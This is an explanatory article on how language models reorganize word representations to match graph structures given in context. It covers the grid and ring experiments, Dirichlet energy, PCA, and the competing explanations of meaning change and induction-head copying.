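# How language models reorganize their representations to fit new structures given in context

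## Background: the graph-tracing experiment and how its results are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction, and these normally stay fixed when the model is used. The model's behaviour can still change in response to the text it is reading, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, a model shown a few examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt will often go on to do it.

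In *In-Context Learning of Representations* (*ICLR*), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model long strings of familiar words such as apple, milk and sand. The order of the words came from a random walk on a grid, with no mention of the grid in the prompt. After enough of this text, the lists of numbers that stand for the words inside the model had shifted into roughly the layout of the grid.

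The interpretation of this change is disputed. The model may be giving the words new meanings for the length of the prompt, or the layout may be a side effect of induction circuits, the parts of a model that repeat earlier sequences. Alternatively, the model may be selecting a structure it could already represent, or the change may resemble what decision theorists call awareness growth, in which an agent becomes able to conceive of possibilities it could not consider before.

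### What a model computes while it reads

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in most of these experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries. A word's starting vector is the same wherever the word occurs, which is too crude for most purposes. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives the example of "bank" in a sentence about trees and a pond. The earlier word "pond" makes it clear that "bank" means a riverside rather than a place for money, so the vector for "bank" should take "pond" into account.

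A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer reads the vector at each token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector at one position is called the residual stream, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares to a memory that the model's components write to and read from. Here, a representation is the vector that a model holds for a token at a given layer and position. A prompt of 1,400 tokens therefore produces 1,400 representations at every layer. If "apple" occurs sixty times, it has sixty representations at each layer, and they differ because different text precedes each occurrence.

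Information moves from one position to another through attention heads. A head at the current position scores the current token and every earlier one for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions and adds a transformed version of it to the residual stream. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin start from, the output at position $i$ is

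$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. Training settles how each head does its scoring, while the scores themselves depend on the prompt. This is how a network with frozen weights can treat the same word differently at the start and at the end of a long text.

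Researchers test what a part of the model contributes by removing it and running the model again, which is called ablation. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reproduction and critique of the experiment, uses the bluntest version, which sets a head's output to zero. Because almost any damage makes a model somewhat worse, it also removes random heads for comparison. Researchers can also ablate directions in the representations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) find the few directions that carry information about the graph and set every word to the average value along them, so that the words no longer differ along those directions. For comparison, they do the same with randomly chosen directions.

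### The task

Park and colleagues call the task in-context graph tracing. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. For the main version they took sixteen common words with no obvious connection to one another, each of which the model reads as a single token, and placed them at random on a four-by-four grid (drawn here with rows and columns exchanged, which changes no word's neighbours):

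```
apple   house   box     rock
bird    milk    sand    math
car     plane   sun     code
egg     opera   mango   phone
```

Two words are neighbours if they are next to each other horizontally or vertically, but not diagonally. Corner words have two neighbours, other border words have three, and the four middle words have four.

A random walk on the grid then generates the text. It starts at some word and moves at each step to one of the current word's neighbours, all equally likely. The words it visits form the prompt: apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera, and so on for up to about 1,400 words. The model receives only this sequence, not the grid. At each word it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the experiment measures how much of that probability goes to words the walk could move to. From "milk", for instance, the walk can move to bird, house,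 plane or sand.

Knowledge of ordinary English doesn't help predict the next word, since nothing about milk makes sand a better successor than mango. Park and colleagues deliberately used words with firm associations from training, so that if the model's representations line up with the grid, the alignment must come from the prompt. Neuroscientists had already used a similar design, showing people random walks over pictures instead of words. Brain scans showed a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal–entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation.

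Over a long run, a walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours, so in 1,400 steps a middle word appears about 117 times and a corner word about 58. Consecutive words in the model's input are always neighbours on the grid.

In the ring version, consecutive words are no longer always neighbours. Ten food words sit in a circle, in the order apple, lettuce, grape, fig, carrot, pear, orange, onion, tomato, banana and back to apple. Park and colleagues picked random pairs of neighbours and strung the pairs together, rather than walking around the ring: apple banana, orange onion, fig carrot, grape lettuce. The last word of one pair and the first word of the next are usually not neighbours. Banana and orange, for example, are consecutive in that string but three places apart on the ring. Only the pairs give the model evidence about the ring, and the joins between them are noise.

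Other groups have run variations of the experiment. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, added a five-by-five grid and straight lines of 16 or 25 words, and used pairs instead of walks for the lines. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses three-by-three and four-by-four grids and assigns words to nodes anew in each of 200 trials, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky placement.

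Most of this work depends on open-weight models, because experimenters have to read and alter the residual stream. Besides Llama-3.1-8B, Park and colleagues checked their findings on Llama-3.2-1B and on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Lepori and colleagues used Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion. Matsutani and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. These models are small by late-2026 standards, so their failures on the task are poor evidence about what the strongest current systems can do.

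### From representations to a picture

A word that occurs many times has many representations, which must be combined to plot the word as a single point. Park and colleagues choose a layer and a position in the sequence, then average each word's representations over all its occurrences in the most recent 50 tokens. This gives sixteen class-mean representations, one per word. A corner word occurs only about twice in 50 tokens, so they ran sixteen prompts together, one starting from each word, to make sure that every word had at least one occurrence to average. The reproduction by ICLR Blogposts uses a window of 200 positions instead, at layer 26 of 32.

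Averaging discards the differences between occurrences of a word, including any trace of which word came just before. This hardly matters for drawing the grid, but it matters a good deal for explaining where the grid comes from.

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the sixteen points from 4,096 dimensions onto two so that they can be plotted. It shifts the points so that their average is zero, finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are called principal components, and the first two serve as the horizontal and vertical axes of the plot. If lines drawn between words that are neighbours in the grid form a recognizable grid in the plot, the class means have taken on the grid's layout, at least in those two directions.

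That qualification is needed because sixteen points can spread in up to fifteen independent directions, and the plot shows only two. PCA ranks directions only by spread, so a direction with large spread may have no effect on what the model predicts, and important structure may lie in components the plot leaves out, such as the third and fourth. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such plots can mislead, and they support theirs with numerical measures.

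### Rule-following accuracy

The first measure concerns the model's output. Rule-following accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to the neighbours of the current word. If the walk has reached the word $w_t$, and $\mathcal{N}(w_t)$ is the set of its neighbours, then

$$\text{acc}_t=\sum_{w\in\mathcal{N}(w_t)}p(w\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

In a line of four words, apple–car–bird–water, the neighbors of "car" are "apple" and "bird". If the current word is "car" and the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.45 and "bird" 0.40, its accuracy at that step is their sum, 0.85.

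On the four-by-four grid, a model that gave equal probability to the sixteen words in use would score 0.125 at a corner and 0.25 in the middle. Scores well above that range show that the model is following the links of the graph in some way, but not how it does so. A model that put all its probability on "bird" would score a perfect 1 at "car", although the walk goes back to "apple" half the time. A model could also get that score by repeating "car bird" from earlier in the prompt, without representing the line as a whole.

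### Dirichlet energy

The other main measure concerns the representations. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the class-mean representation of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when the representations of neighbours are close together. The experimenter supplies $A$, which the model never receives, so the measure tests how well the representations fit a graph the experimenter has already chosen.

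Suppose that each of the four words on the line has a representation of just one number: apple 0, car 1, bird 2, water 3. Each of the three edges joins values that differ by 1, and so contributes 1. The sum runs over $i,j$ and over $j,i$, which counts each edge twice, and the energy is 6. Now swap the middle two values, so that car has 2 and bird has 1. The edges contribute 4, 1 and 4, and the energy rises to 18. The same four numbers are in use, but they no longer follow the line. (The proofs in the appendix of Park and colleagues use a form of the energy that counts each edge once, which would give 3 and 9; the comparison comes out the same.)

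A low energy alone does not show that the representations reflect the line. If all four words had the value 1, every difference would be zero and the energy would be at its minimum of zero, but the representations would contain no information about the line or about which word is which. Halving all the values in the first arrangement also lowers the energy, from 6 to 1.5, without changing the words' relative positions.

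Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Lepori and colleagues and Matsutani and colleagues divide the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of words, neighbours or not, so that a uniform shrinking cancels out. Lepori and colleagues also report a distance correlation, which checks whether words that are many steps apart on the graph have representations that are far apart. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis after standardizing the representations, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Identical representations have a standard deviation of zero, so the trivial solution drops out. Applied to the four-word line, the first two of these corrections give:

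| Values for apple, car, bird, water | Energy | Energy ÷ total over all pairs | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Three of the six pairs on this line are neighbours, so four words at equal distances from one another would get 0.5 in the third column. The swapped arrangement gets 0.45, which is only slightly better.

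Over the 1,400 words of a walk, the model's representations shift towards the grid and its predictions improve, while its weights stay the same. The model may have acquired a structure that it could not represent before, or it may have selected one that it already could.

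## The view that the model reorganizes what words mean to it

Park and colleagues interpret the new layout as a change of meaning. Training gives a model a fairly settled representation of each common word, and they wanted to know whether a text can displace it. Their example is an announcement that a new product is called "strawberry". A model that reads the announcement should stop treating the word as the name of a fruit, at least for the rest of that text. Walks on a grid are a simpler version of this situation, because the text gives each word only new relations to other words.

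### Meaning as role

The claim comes from conceptual role semantics, a family of philosophical theories on which the meaning of a representation is the role it plays in an agent's perception, thinking and decisions. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, supports the idea with the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics. Students learn "force" and "mass" together, by solving problems with them, because neither word has a definition in simpler terms. A word's role can also vary from one body of text to another. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, used the word "principle" in a way that no modern term matches. Block argues that a reader has to pick up something like their usage to follow them.

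Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, distinguishes using symbols to communicate from using them to calculate, as when adding a column of figures, and treats calculation as basic. On this view, it makes sense to look for changes of meaning inside a model. If a text gives "milk" a new role in the model's computation, the word has a new meaning in the model, and its representation should change.

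How far the theory supports this reading depends on which roles count towards meaning, and its proponents disagree about that. If all roles count, every new association changes a word's meaning. Someone who learns from a seating plan that Ann sits next to Bob has then changed what "Ann" means to them, and the claim about language models is true but unremarkable. Block points out that a proponent can instead count only some roles, such as the rules that explain the rest of a word's use. Park and colleagues would then have to show that standing next to "sand" is one of those roles for "milk". Graph tracing can't show this, because it measures only which word comes next. Block also says the theory has yet to explain how to tell the correction of an old practice from a change to a new one.

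Harman adds that a concept's role includes its relations to things in the world. The strawberry announcement creates such a relation by giving the word a new thing to refer to, whereas a random walk relates words only to other words. Some supporters of the theory split meaning into an internal role and an external link to things, in which case graph tracing could change at most the internal role.

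### Layouts across graphs, layers and models

For the four-by-four grid, Park and colleagues plotted the class-mean representations from layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B after 200, 400 and 1,400 words, and the grid emerges as the number of words increases. For the ring of ten foods, they used 100 and 400 words and compared four layers. The representations also take on the layout of their third graph, a honeycomb with 30 words at its corners, but they fit it less closely.

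The ring gives the most direct evidence that a text can override an association from training. "Apple" and "orange" are both fruits, and at layer 6 their representations lie near each other. On the ring, the two words are four steps apart, where five is the maximum, and by about layer 26 their representations are almost opposite. A longer context makes the opposition clearer. The early layers still reflect the ordinary relation between the words, while the later layers, in the same pass through the model, reflect the relation in the prompt.

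The grid in the plots is slightly irregular, wide in the middle and squeezed at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since a walk passes through each of the four middle words more often than through any word on the border. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, reproduce the grid on the same model and trace the distortion to how attention averages over a word's neighbours, giving more weight to the common ones. Two of the three also worked on Park and colleagues' paper.

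All the other Llama and Gemma 2 models that Park and colleagues tested also developed the layouts, including a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained to follow instructions. In the smallest Llama model, however, the ring appeared in the second and third principal components rather than the first two, and the researchers plotted the ring from a layer between 10 and 20, depending on the model. Being able to choose the layer and components gives experimenters some freedom to find a ring, so the energy measurements are better evidence than the plots. Lepori and colleagues made similar measurements on newer models and report that, for some combinations of model and graph, the layout forms early and then degrades as the text goes on.

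### The days of the week

The words on the grid have no strong order of their own to compete with the one in the text. The days of the week are a harder test, because Engels and colleagues had found that language models represent them in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring that links days not adjacent in the calendar, and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from that ring.

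At layer 21, the model held both the old and new arrangements of the days, in different directions. In the first two principal components, the days still formed a circle in calendar order, and the lines between new neighbours crossed it to form a star. In the third and fourth components, the same lines formed a simple ring, with the days in the new order.

The calendar circle and a new ring of days can coexist in the model's representations. Suppose the new ring runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. Seven points can spread in six independent directions, which is room for three circles at right angles to one another, and in this example the calendar circle and the new circle are exactly perpendicular. If both have radius 1, two days that are neighbours on the new ring are 1.56 apart on the calendar circle and 0.87 apart on the new one. As long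 as the model keeps the calendar circle, that circle adds a fixed amount to the Dirichlet energy of the new graph. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that the energy fell in components 3 and 4, which hold the new ring.

At first the model's predictions followed the calendar, so after "Monday" it favoured the days next to Monday. Once the pairs failed to follow the calendar, those predictions fell sharply and then faded slowly. Predictions that fit the new ring rose later, so for a stretch of text the model had largely dropped the old order but had not yet picked up the new one.

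With enough text, then, the model's output follows the new order, while the old order still accounts for the largest spread among the representations. This is a problem for treating the first two components as a picture of what the words currently mean to the model, since here they mostly hold an order the model has stopped following. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, an earlier workshop abstract on the work, describes examples in the prompt as overriding the model's prior by building a representation in other dimensions, whereas the published paper describes the new structure as present in the representations but "unable to dominate" the old one.

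A model can represent two structures at once even when both come from the prompt. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on two competing graphs and found that at intermediate proportions the representations contained both layouts, in sets of directions at right angles to each other.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the calendar circle itself, again in Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They moved the representation of the day around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions barely changed near each of the seven days but changed quickly between them. The circle also doesn't seem to represent time within a day. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while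 adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and a phrase like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. A ring in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a continuous cycle, including when the ring forms in context.

### A parallel in human brain scans

Park and colleagues compare their result with experiments on people, chiefly one in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* (Garvert, Dolan and Behrens, 2017). Twenty-three participants saw a sequence of pictures of objects while they learned which button to press for each object's orientation. They didn't know that a random walk on a graph determined the order of the objects. On a later day, the experimenters scanned the participants' brains while showing them seven of the objects in random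 order.

A brain region responds less to an object if it has just processed a similar one, and the analysis relied on this effect. In the entorhinal cortex, the response to an object was weaker when the preceding object had been close to it on the graph. The experimenters reconstructed a map from these responses, and distances on it correlated with the number of links between objects on the graph (r = 0.65). No participant reported noticing any structure in the sequence.

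The brain signal does resemble the language model's representations, but this doesn't favour the meaning reading in particular. The signal was best predicted by a weighted sum of future states, which represents each object by the objects likely to follow it, giving nearer ones more weight. Representations that average over neighbours would produce something similar.

The timescales also differ, since the model's layout forms within a single prompt, while the participants' knowledge lasted at least overnight. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026) trained 23 people on two graphs with the same shape but with the objects in different places. A map of the shared shape, independent of which object sat where, appeared in the medial prefrontal cortex only in a second scanning session, one to seven days after the first. The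 participants' medial temporal lobes, which include the entorhinal cortex, reflected both the graph they needed at that moment and the one they didn't. The irrelevant graph also had a small effect on their choices. This finding is closer to the days-of-the-week result than the grid result is, because in both cases an arrangement persists after it has stopped being useful.

### How sudden the change is

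Park and colleagues also claim that the reorganization is sudden. They plotted rule-following accuracy and the Dirichlet energy at layers 18 and 30 against context length. On the grid, the ring and the honeycomb, the energy reached its lowest value shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. The order was the same in the other models.

Accuracy rose slowly at first and then steeply. To locate the turning point, they fitted two straight line segments to the curve, with context length on a logarithmic scale. On square grids with $m$ words along each side, the turning point came later as $m$ grew, following a power law, so each doubling of $m$ multiplied the required context by the same factor. The turning point also followed a power law on honeycombs of different sizes.

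The logarithmic scale makes the change look more abrupt than it is. A model whose accuracy rose steadily by 0.09 for every 100 words would gain 0.08 between the 10th word and the 100th, and 0.81 between the 100th and the 1,000th. Those two stretches have equal width on a logarithmic axis, so the curve would seem to have a slow phase and a fast one. The regular shift with graph size is more informative because it ties the turning point to the amount of structure in the text, although any learner that has to see a link before using it will need more text for a larger graph. Park and colleagues did compare the curves with two simple copying baselines, and neither fitted.

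### The energy-minimization hypothesis

To explain the layouts, Park and colleagues propose that the model internally minimizes an energy to find the right structure. Their formal hypothesis is only that the Dirichlet energy of the representations at a given layer falls as the context grows, and the measurements support it. Minimizing that energy would also require the model to estimate the graph's links from the text as it went along, because the energy depends on those links and the model never receives them.

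If the representations do minimize the energy, their PCA plot has a predictable shape. To see why, consider ways of assigning one number to each word, scaled so that the squares of the numbers add up to 1. The assignment with the lowest energy gives every word the same number. The next one, $z^{(2)}$, has the lowest energy among those at right angles to the first, and $z^{(3)}$ has the lowest among those at right angles to both. For the line apple–car–bird–water, counting each link once, they are:

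| Pattern | apple | car | bird | water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^{(1)}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $z^{(2)}$ | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.59 |
| $z^{(3)}$ | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |

The spectral embedding of the graph uses $z^{(2)}$ as the horizontal coordinate and $z^{(3)}$ as the vertical one. Here it puts the four words in the right order along a U-shaped curve. The same method gives a circle for a ring, and for a square grid it gives a grid of straight lines that lie closer together towards the edges.

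Park and colleagues prove that PCA of an energy-minimizing representation yields exactly this drawing. Stack the class means into a matrix $H$ with one row per word. Any such matrix is a combination of patterns over the words, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, each at right angles to the others, with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, and its energy splits into separate parts:

$$E(H)=\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,E(u_k)$$

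Without a further condition, the minimum energy would be zero, with all the words at the same point. The theorem therefore sets a different lower bound on each of several strengths. The energy is then lowest when every strength equals its lower bound and the strongest pattern has the lowest-energy shape, $z^{(1)}$, the next strongest has $z^{(2)}$, and so on. PCA first subtracts the average over all words, which removes the constant pattern $z^{(1)}$, so the first two principal components are $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$.

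Park and colleagues checked this against Llama-3.1-8B by computing the cosine similarity between each component and the matching pattern, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

| Graph | Component 1 and $z^{(2)}$ | Component 2 and $z^{(3)}$ | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 | last |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 | 10 |
| Honeycomb | 0.745 | 0.755 | last |

Unrelated patterns over this many words would typically score between 0.15 and 0.27, so even the honeycomb's score is well above chance. Its match is still loose, because the predicted pattern accounts for only a little over half of each component's variation.

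The theorem shows that minimizing the energy with the floors in place produces the spectral drawing, but other processes can produce the same drawing. The theorem also does not explain the floors, that is, why the model keeps the words apart. Yang and colleagues argue that the falling energy results from how attention combines the words and does not cause the layout.

### The percolation analogy

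The energy argument also suggests a reason for the turning point. Suppose the links the model has picked up so far connect the words into several separate clusters. A representation that puts all the words in each cluster at a single point then has zero energy, and there are as many independent zero-energy patterns as clusters. PCA of an energy-minimizing representation would show these patterns first, and they contain no information about how the words are arranged within a cluster. A recognizable drawing of the graph could appear only after the clusters had joined.

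In physics, a similar process is called bond percolation. It adds links at random to a set of unconnected nodes. Below a certain density of links, the graph has only small clusters, and above it, one cluster spans much of the graph. Park and colleagues suggest that the kink in the accuracy curve may be a transition of this kind, though they call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, which blurs any sharp threshold, and a proper test of the scaling would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

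The analogy is also harder to apply to the grid, because the links in a single random walk always form one connected piece, since each step starts where the last one ended. Separate clusters can arise only if the model needs to see a link several times before picking it up, so that the links it has picked up are a scattered subset of those in the text. The model may well work this way, but the analogy then depends on that assumption. It suits the ring better, where the text consists of random pairs. Ten words on a ring form a single piece once at least nine of the ten links have appeared, which takes about 19 random pairs on average.

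### What the timing shows about cause

Park and colleagues infer from the order of events that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions, and that the reorganization allows it to do the task well. Work published in ICLR Blogposts disputes that inference and argues that the layout of the representations is a by-product of how the model solves the task.

The model's predictions can't feed back into its representations, because the words in the prompt come from the walk whatever the model predicts. The main alternative to the layout driving the predictions is that one process drives both and the layout shows the effect earlier. This difference in timing would appear even if neither influenced the other. Class means average over many occurrences of a word and over several prompts, so they can register a weak trend. Accuracy is the total probability of the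 valid words, so even if the signal inside the model grows at a constant rate, accuracy stays low and then rises steeply as those words overtake the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if the valid words' combined score climbs steadily from 0 to 10 while the combined score of all other words stays at 5, the probability of a valid word is 0.05 when their score is 2, 0.5 at 5 and 0.95 at 8.

The timing is evidence against one simple account, in which the layout appears only after the model already predicts well. But to show that the model uses the layout, an experimenter has to change the layout and see whether the predictions change to match. Park and colleagues made a first attempt at this by moving words along the leading principal components, and the predictions partly did.

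## The view that the map is a by-product of copying and averaging

A simpler explanation does not require the model to give the words new meanings. Arditi, who reproduced the experiment for ICLR Blogposts, argues that Llama-3.1-8B solves graph tracing by repeating word pairs from earlier in the context. On this account, the grid appears in the plots because the circuit that copies the pairs also blends each word's representation with those of its neighbours. Researchers had described this circuit several years before anyone tested a model on a grid of words.

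### Copying on a short walk

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a rule that language models learn early in training: if word B followed word A earlier in the text, predict B the next time A appears. The rule works for any A and B, even pairs that never occurred together in the training data, because it relies only on the current text.

Two attention heads in different layers carry out the rule, and together they form an induction circuit. For example, a walk on the grid might begin apple, bird, milk, house, apple.

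1. A previous-token head copies information from each position into the next one. The representation of "bird" at position 2 then contains a trace of "apple", the representation of "milk" at position 3 contains a trace of "bird", and so on.
2. At position 5 the current word is "apple" again. An induction head in a later layer matches it against the traces and gives most of its attention to position 2, which has the trace of "apple".
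3. The induction head copies "bird" from position 2 into the current position, which raises the probability that the model gives to "bird" as the next word.

The walk moves only along links of the grid, so any word that followed "apple" earlier is a neighbour of "apple". "Bird" and any other word the circuit could copy here are therefore valid next steps. The circuit needs no information about rows, columns or distances.

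If the walk now goes to "house", the representation at position 6 also receives a trace of "apple". The next time "apple" appears, the induction head has two matches and can divide its attention between them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes such a "statistical induction head" in a small transformer. The first attention layer attends to the previous item in the sequence, and the second attends to the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current item. This counts how often each successor has occurred, and the model uses the counts to make its prediction.

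Copying a word's earlier successor is guaranteed to give a valid step only when the context is a walk. The ring experiment used random pairs of neighbours, so the copied word may be the start of the next pair, which need not be a neighbour. On a ring of ten, each of a word's two neighbours follows it about 30% of the time, and each of the other eight words (including the word itself) about 5% of the time. Copying earlier successors in proportion to how often they occurred would therefore give a neighbour about 60% of the time. Arditi tested only the four-by-four grid.

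Llama was worth testing directly because the earlier evidence on large models was less direct. Olsson and colleagues drew on 34 models and more than 50,000 head ablations, but they describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also describes the two kinds of head as sufficient for this behaviour in a two-layer model, but the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

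Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. Their "memorization solution" scores 1 if the current word has already appeared in the text and 0 otherwise. If the text consisted of $l$ words drawn at random from $n$, the chance that the current word had appeared would be

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 16 words, copying would reach an accuracy of 0.998 after 100 words of text, whereas Llama-3.1-8B needs about 1,000 words to reach 0.90. Park and colleagues also compared the model with copying on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25, assuming that copying requires either one earlier sighting of a word or two. Neither assumption gave a curve that fitted the model's accuracy, and they inferred that the model was probably doing something more interesting than copying.

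The comparison rules out a perfect copier that succeeds after one or two sightings. A real circuit is less efficient, because its heads also attend to irrelevant positions and the copied word has to outscore the rest of the vocabulary. It could improve slowly over hundreds of words by copying alone. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* plots similar curves but treats them only as marking the point where copying becomes possible.

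### Removing the copying heads

Arditi found the relevant heads using text unrelated to the grids, made of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. During the repetition, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence, while a previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one. Arditi scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B for each behaviour and ranked them, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and ran the model on sixteen walks of 1,400 words, one from each starting word. As a control, Arditi removed 32 random heads that were not in the top 32 of either list, and repeated this with four different sets.

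| Heads removed | Accuracy at the end of the walk | Layout in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear grid |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not shown |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | grid remains |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | grid lost |

Removing 32 previous-token heads, 3% of the model's heads, takes away most of its ability to do the task, since a model that spread its probability evenly over the sixteen words would score about 0.20. jackransome repeated this ablation in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* and got a score of 0.28.

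Without the top induction heads, the model still improves as the text gets longer, probably because weaker induction heads partly make up for their absence. Its accuracy levels off without the previous-token heads, which fits the circuit, since every induction head depends on the output of previous-token heads.

In the abstract for ICLR Blogposts, Arditi claims that induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance. The ablations support the weaker claim that the model needs these heads for most of its performance, but they don't show that the heads are enough on their own. Setting these heads to zero may also disrupt other computations that use their output. Random heads are a lenient control for this because most of them matter little on any text. A stricter control would remove heads that do no copying but are as important for ordinary text as the induction heads.

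With 32 induction heads removed, accuracy falls to 0.40, but the grid still appears in the plots. The model can therefore hold the layout without being able to do the task well, which is a problem for the claim that the reorganization makes good predictions possible.

Arditi's ablations don't show that the model ignores the layout. If previous-token heads built the layout and induction heads used it to choose the next word, removing induction heads would lower accuracy but leave the layout intact, and removing previous-token heads would ruin both. This is what Arditi found. Ruling out this possibility would require removing the layout without lowering accuracy, but when jackransome tried to remove the layout's main directions, accuracy fell moderately. The evidence that the layout is a by-product therefore comes less from the ablations than from an argument that previous-token heads would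 produce it anyway.

### How averaging over neighbours draws a map

A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current word's representation, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. The representation of "milk" might include information about "sand" at one occurrence and about "house" at another. Over many occurrences, the walk arrives at "milk" from each of its four neighbours about equally often, so the class-mean representation of "milk" is roughly its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors.

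Arditi tested whether this is enough to draw a grid, using a toy model with no language model in it. Each of the sixteen words gets a random vector $e_i$ with 4,096 entries, and a PCA plot of these vectors is a shapeless cloud. A single round of neighbour mixing then replaces each vector with

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. After this one step, the PCA plot shows a clear four-by-four grid.

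The reason is easiest to see on a ring of six words, say apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane and back to apple. Any assignment of numbers to the six words is a sum of wave patterns that go around the ring $k$ times, with $k$ from 0 to 3. Along a wave with $k$ cycles, neighbouring words differ by an angle $\theta = 60^\circ k$. Averaging a word's two neighbours gives

$$\frac{\cos\theta(i-1)+\cos\theta(i+1)}{2}=\cos\theta\,\cos\theta i$$

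so the averaging leaves the shape of the wave alone and multiplies it by $\cos\theta$. Adding the word's own value makes the factor $1+\cos\theta$.

| Pattern | Values on the six words | Neighbour average multiplies it by | Mixing multiplies it by | Variance after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ($k=0$) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | removed by PCA |
| One wave ($k=1$) | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
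| Two waves ($k=2$) | 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alternating ($k=3$) | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The one-wave and two-wave patterns each have a partner, the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so with the alternating pattern there are five patterns besides the constant one. Random vectors with 4,096 entries are almost exactly at right angles to each other, so all five start with nearly the same variance. After one round of mixing, each one-wave pattern has nine times the variance of each two-wave pattern, and the alternating pattern has disappeared. The two one-wave patterns together account for 90% of the variance, so PCA uses them as its two axes. Plotting a wave against its shifted partner puts the six words at equal steps around a circle, in ring order.

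This works only if the mixing keeps the word's own vector. Averaging the neighbours alone would multiply the patterns by 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so the alternating pattern would be strongest and the plot would mainly separate every other word from the rest. In a transformer, the residual stream supplies the word's own vector, because each head adds its output to what is already there.

On the four-by-four grid, the margin is narrower. By the same calculation, each of the two patterns that draw the grid has about 1.4 times the variance of the next strongest pattern, and together they account for a little over a third of the total. They still come first, so the plot shows a grid, but most of the differences between the words lie in directions outside the plot. In the ring experiment, the joins between pairs weaken the effect but don't change its form. Because a word at a join can follow any word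 in the ring, the joins on average add the same vector to every word, and PCA subtracts that vector.

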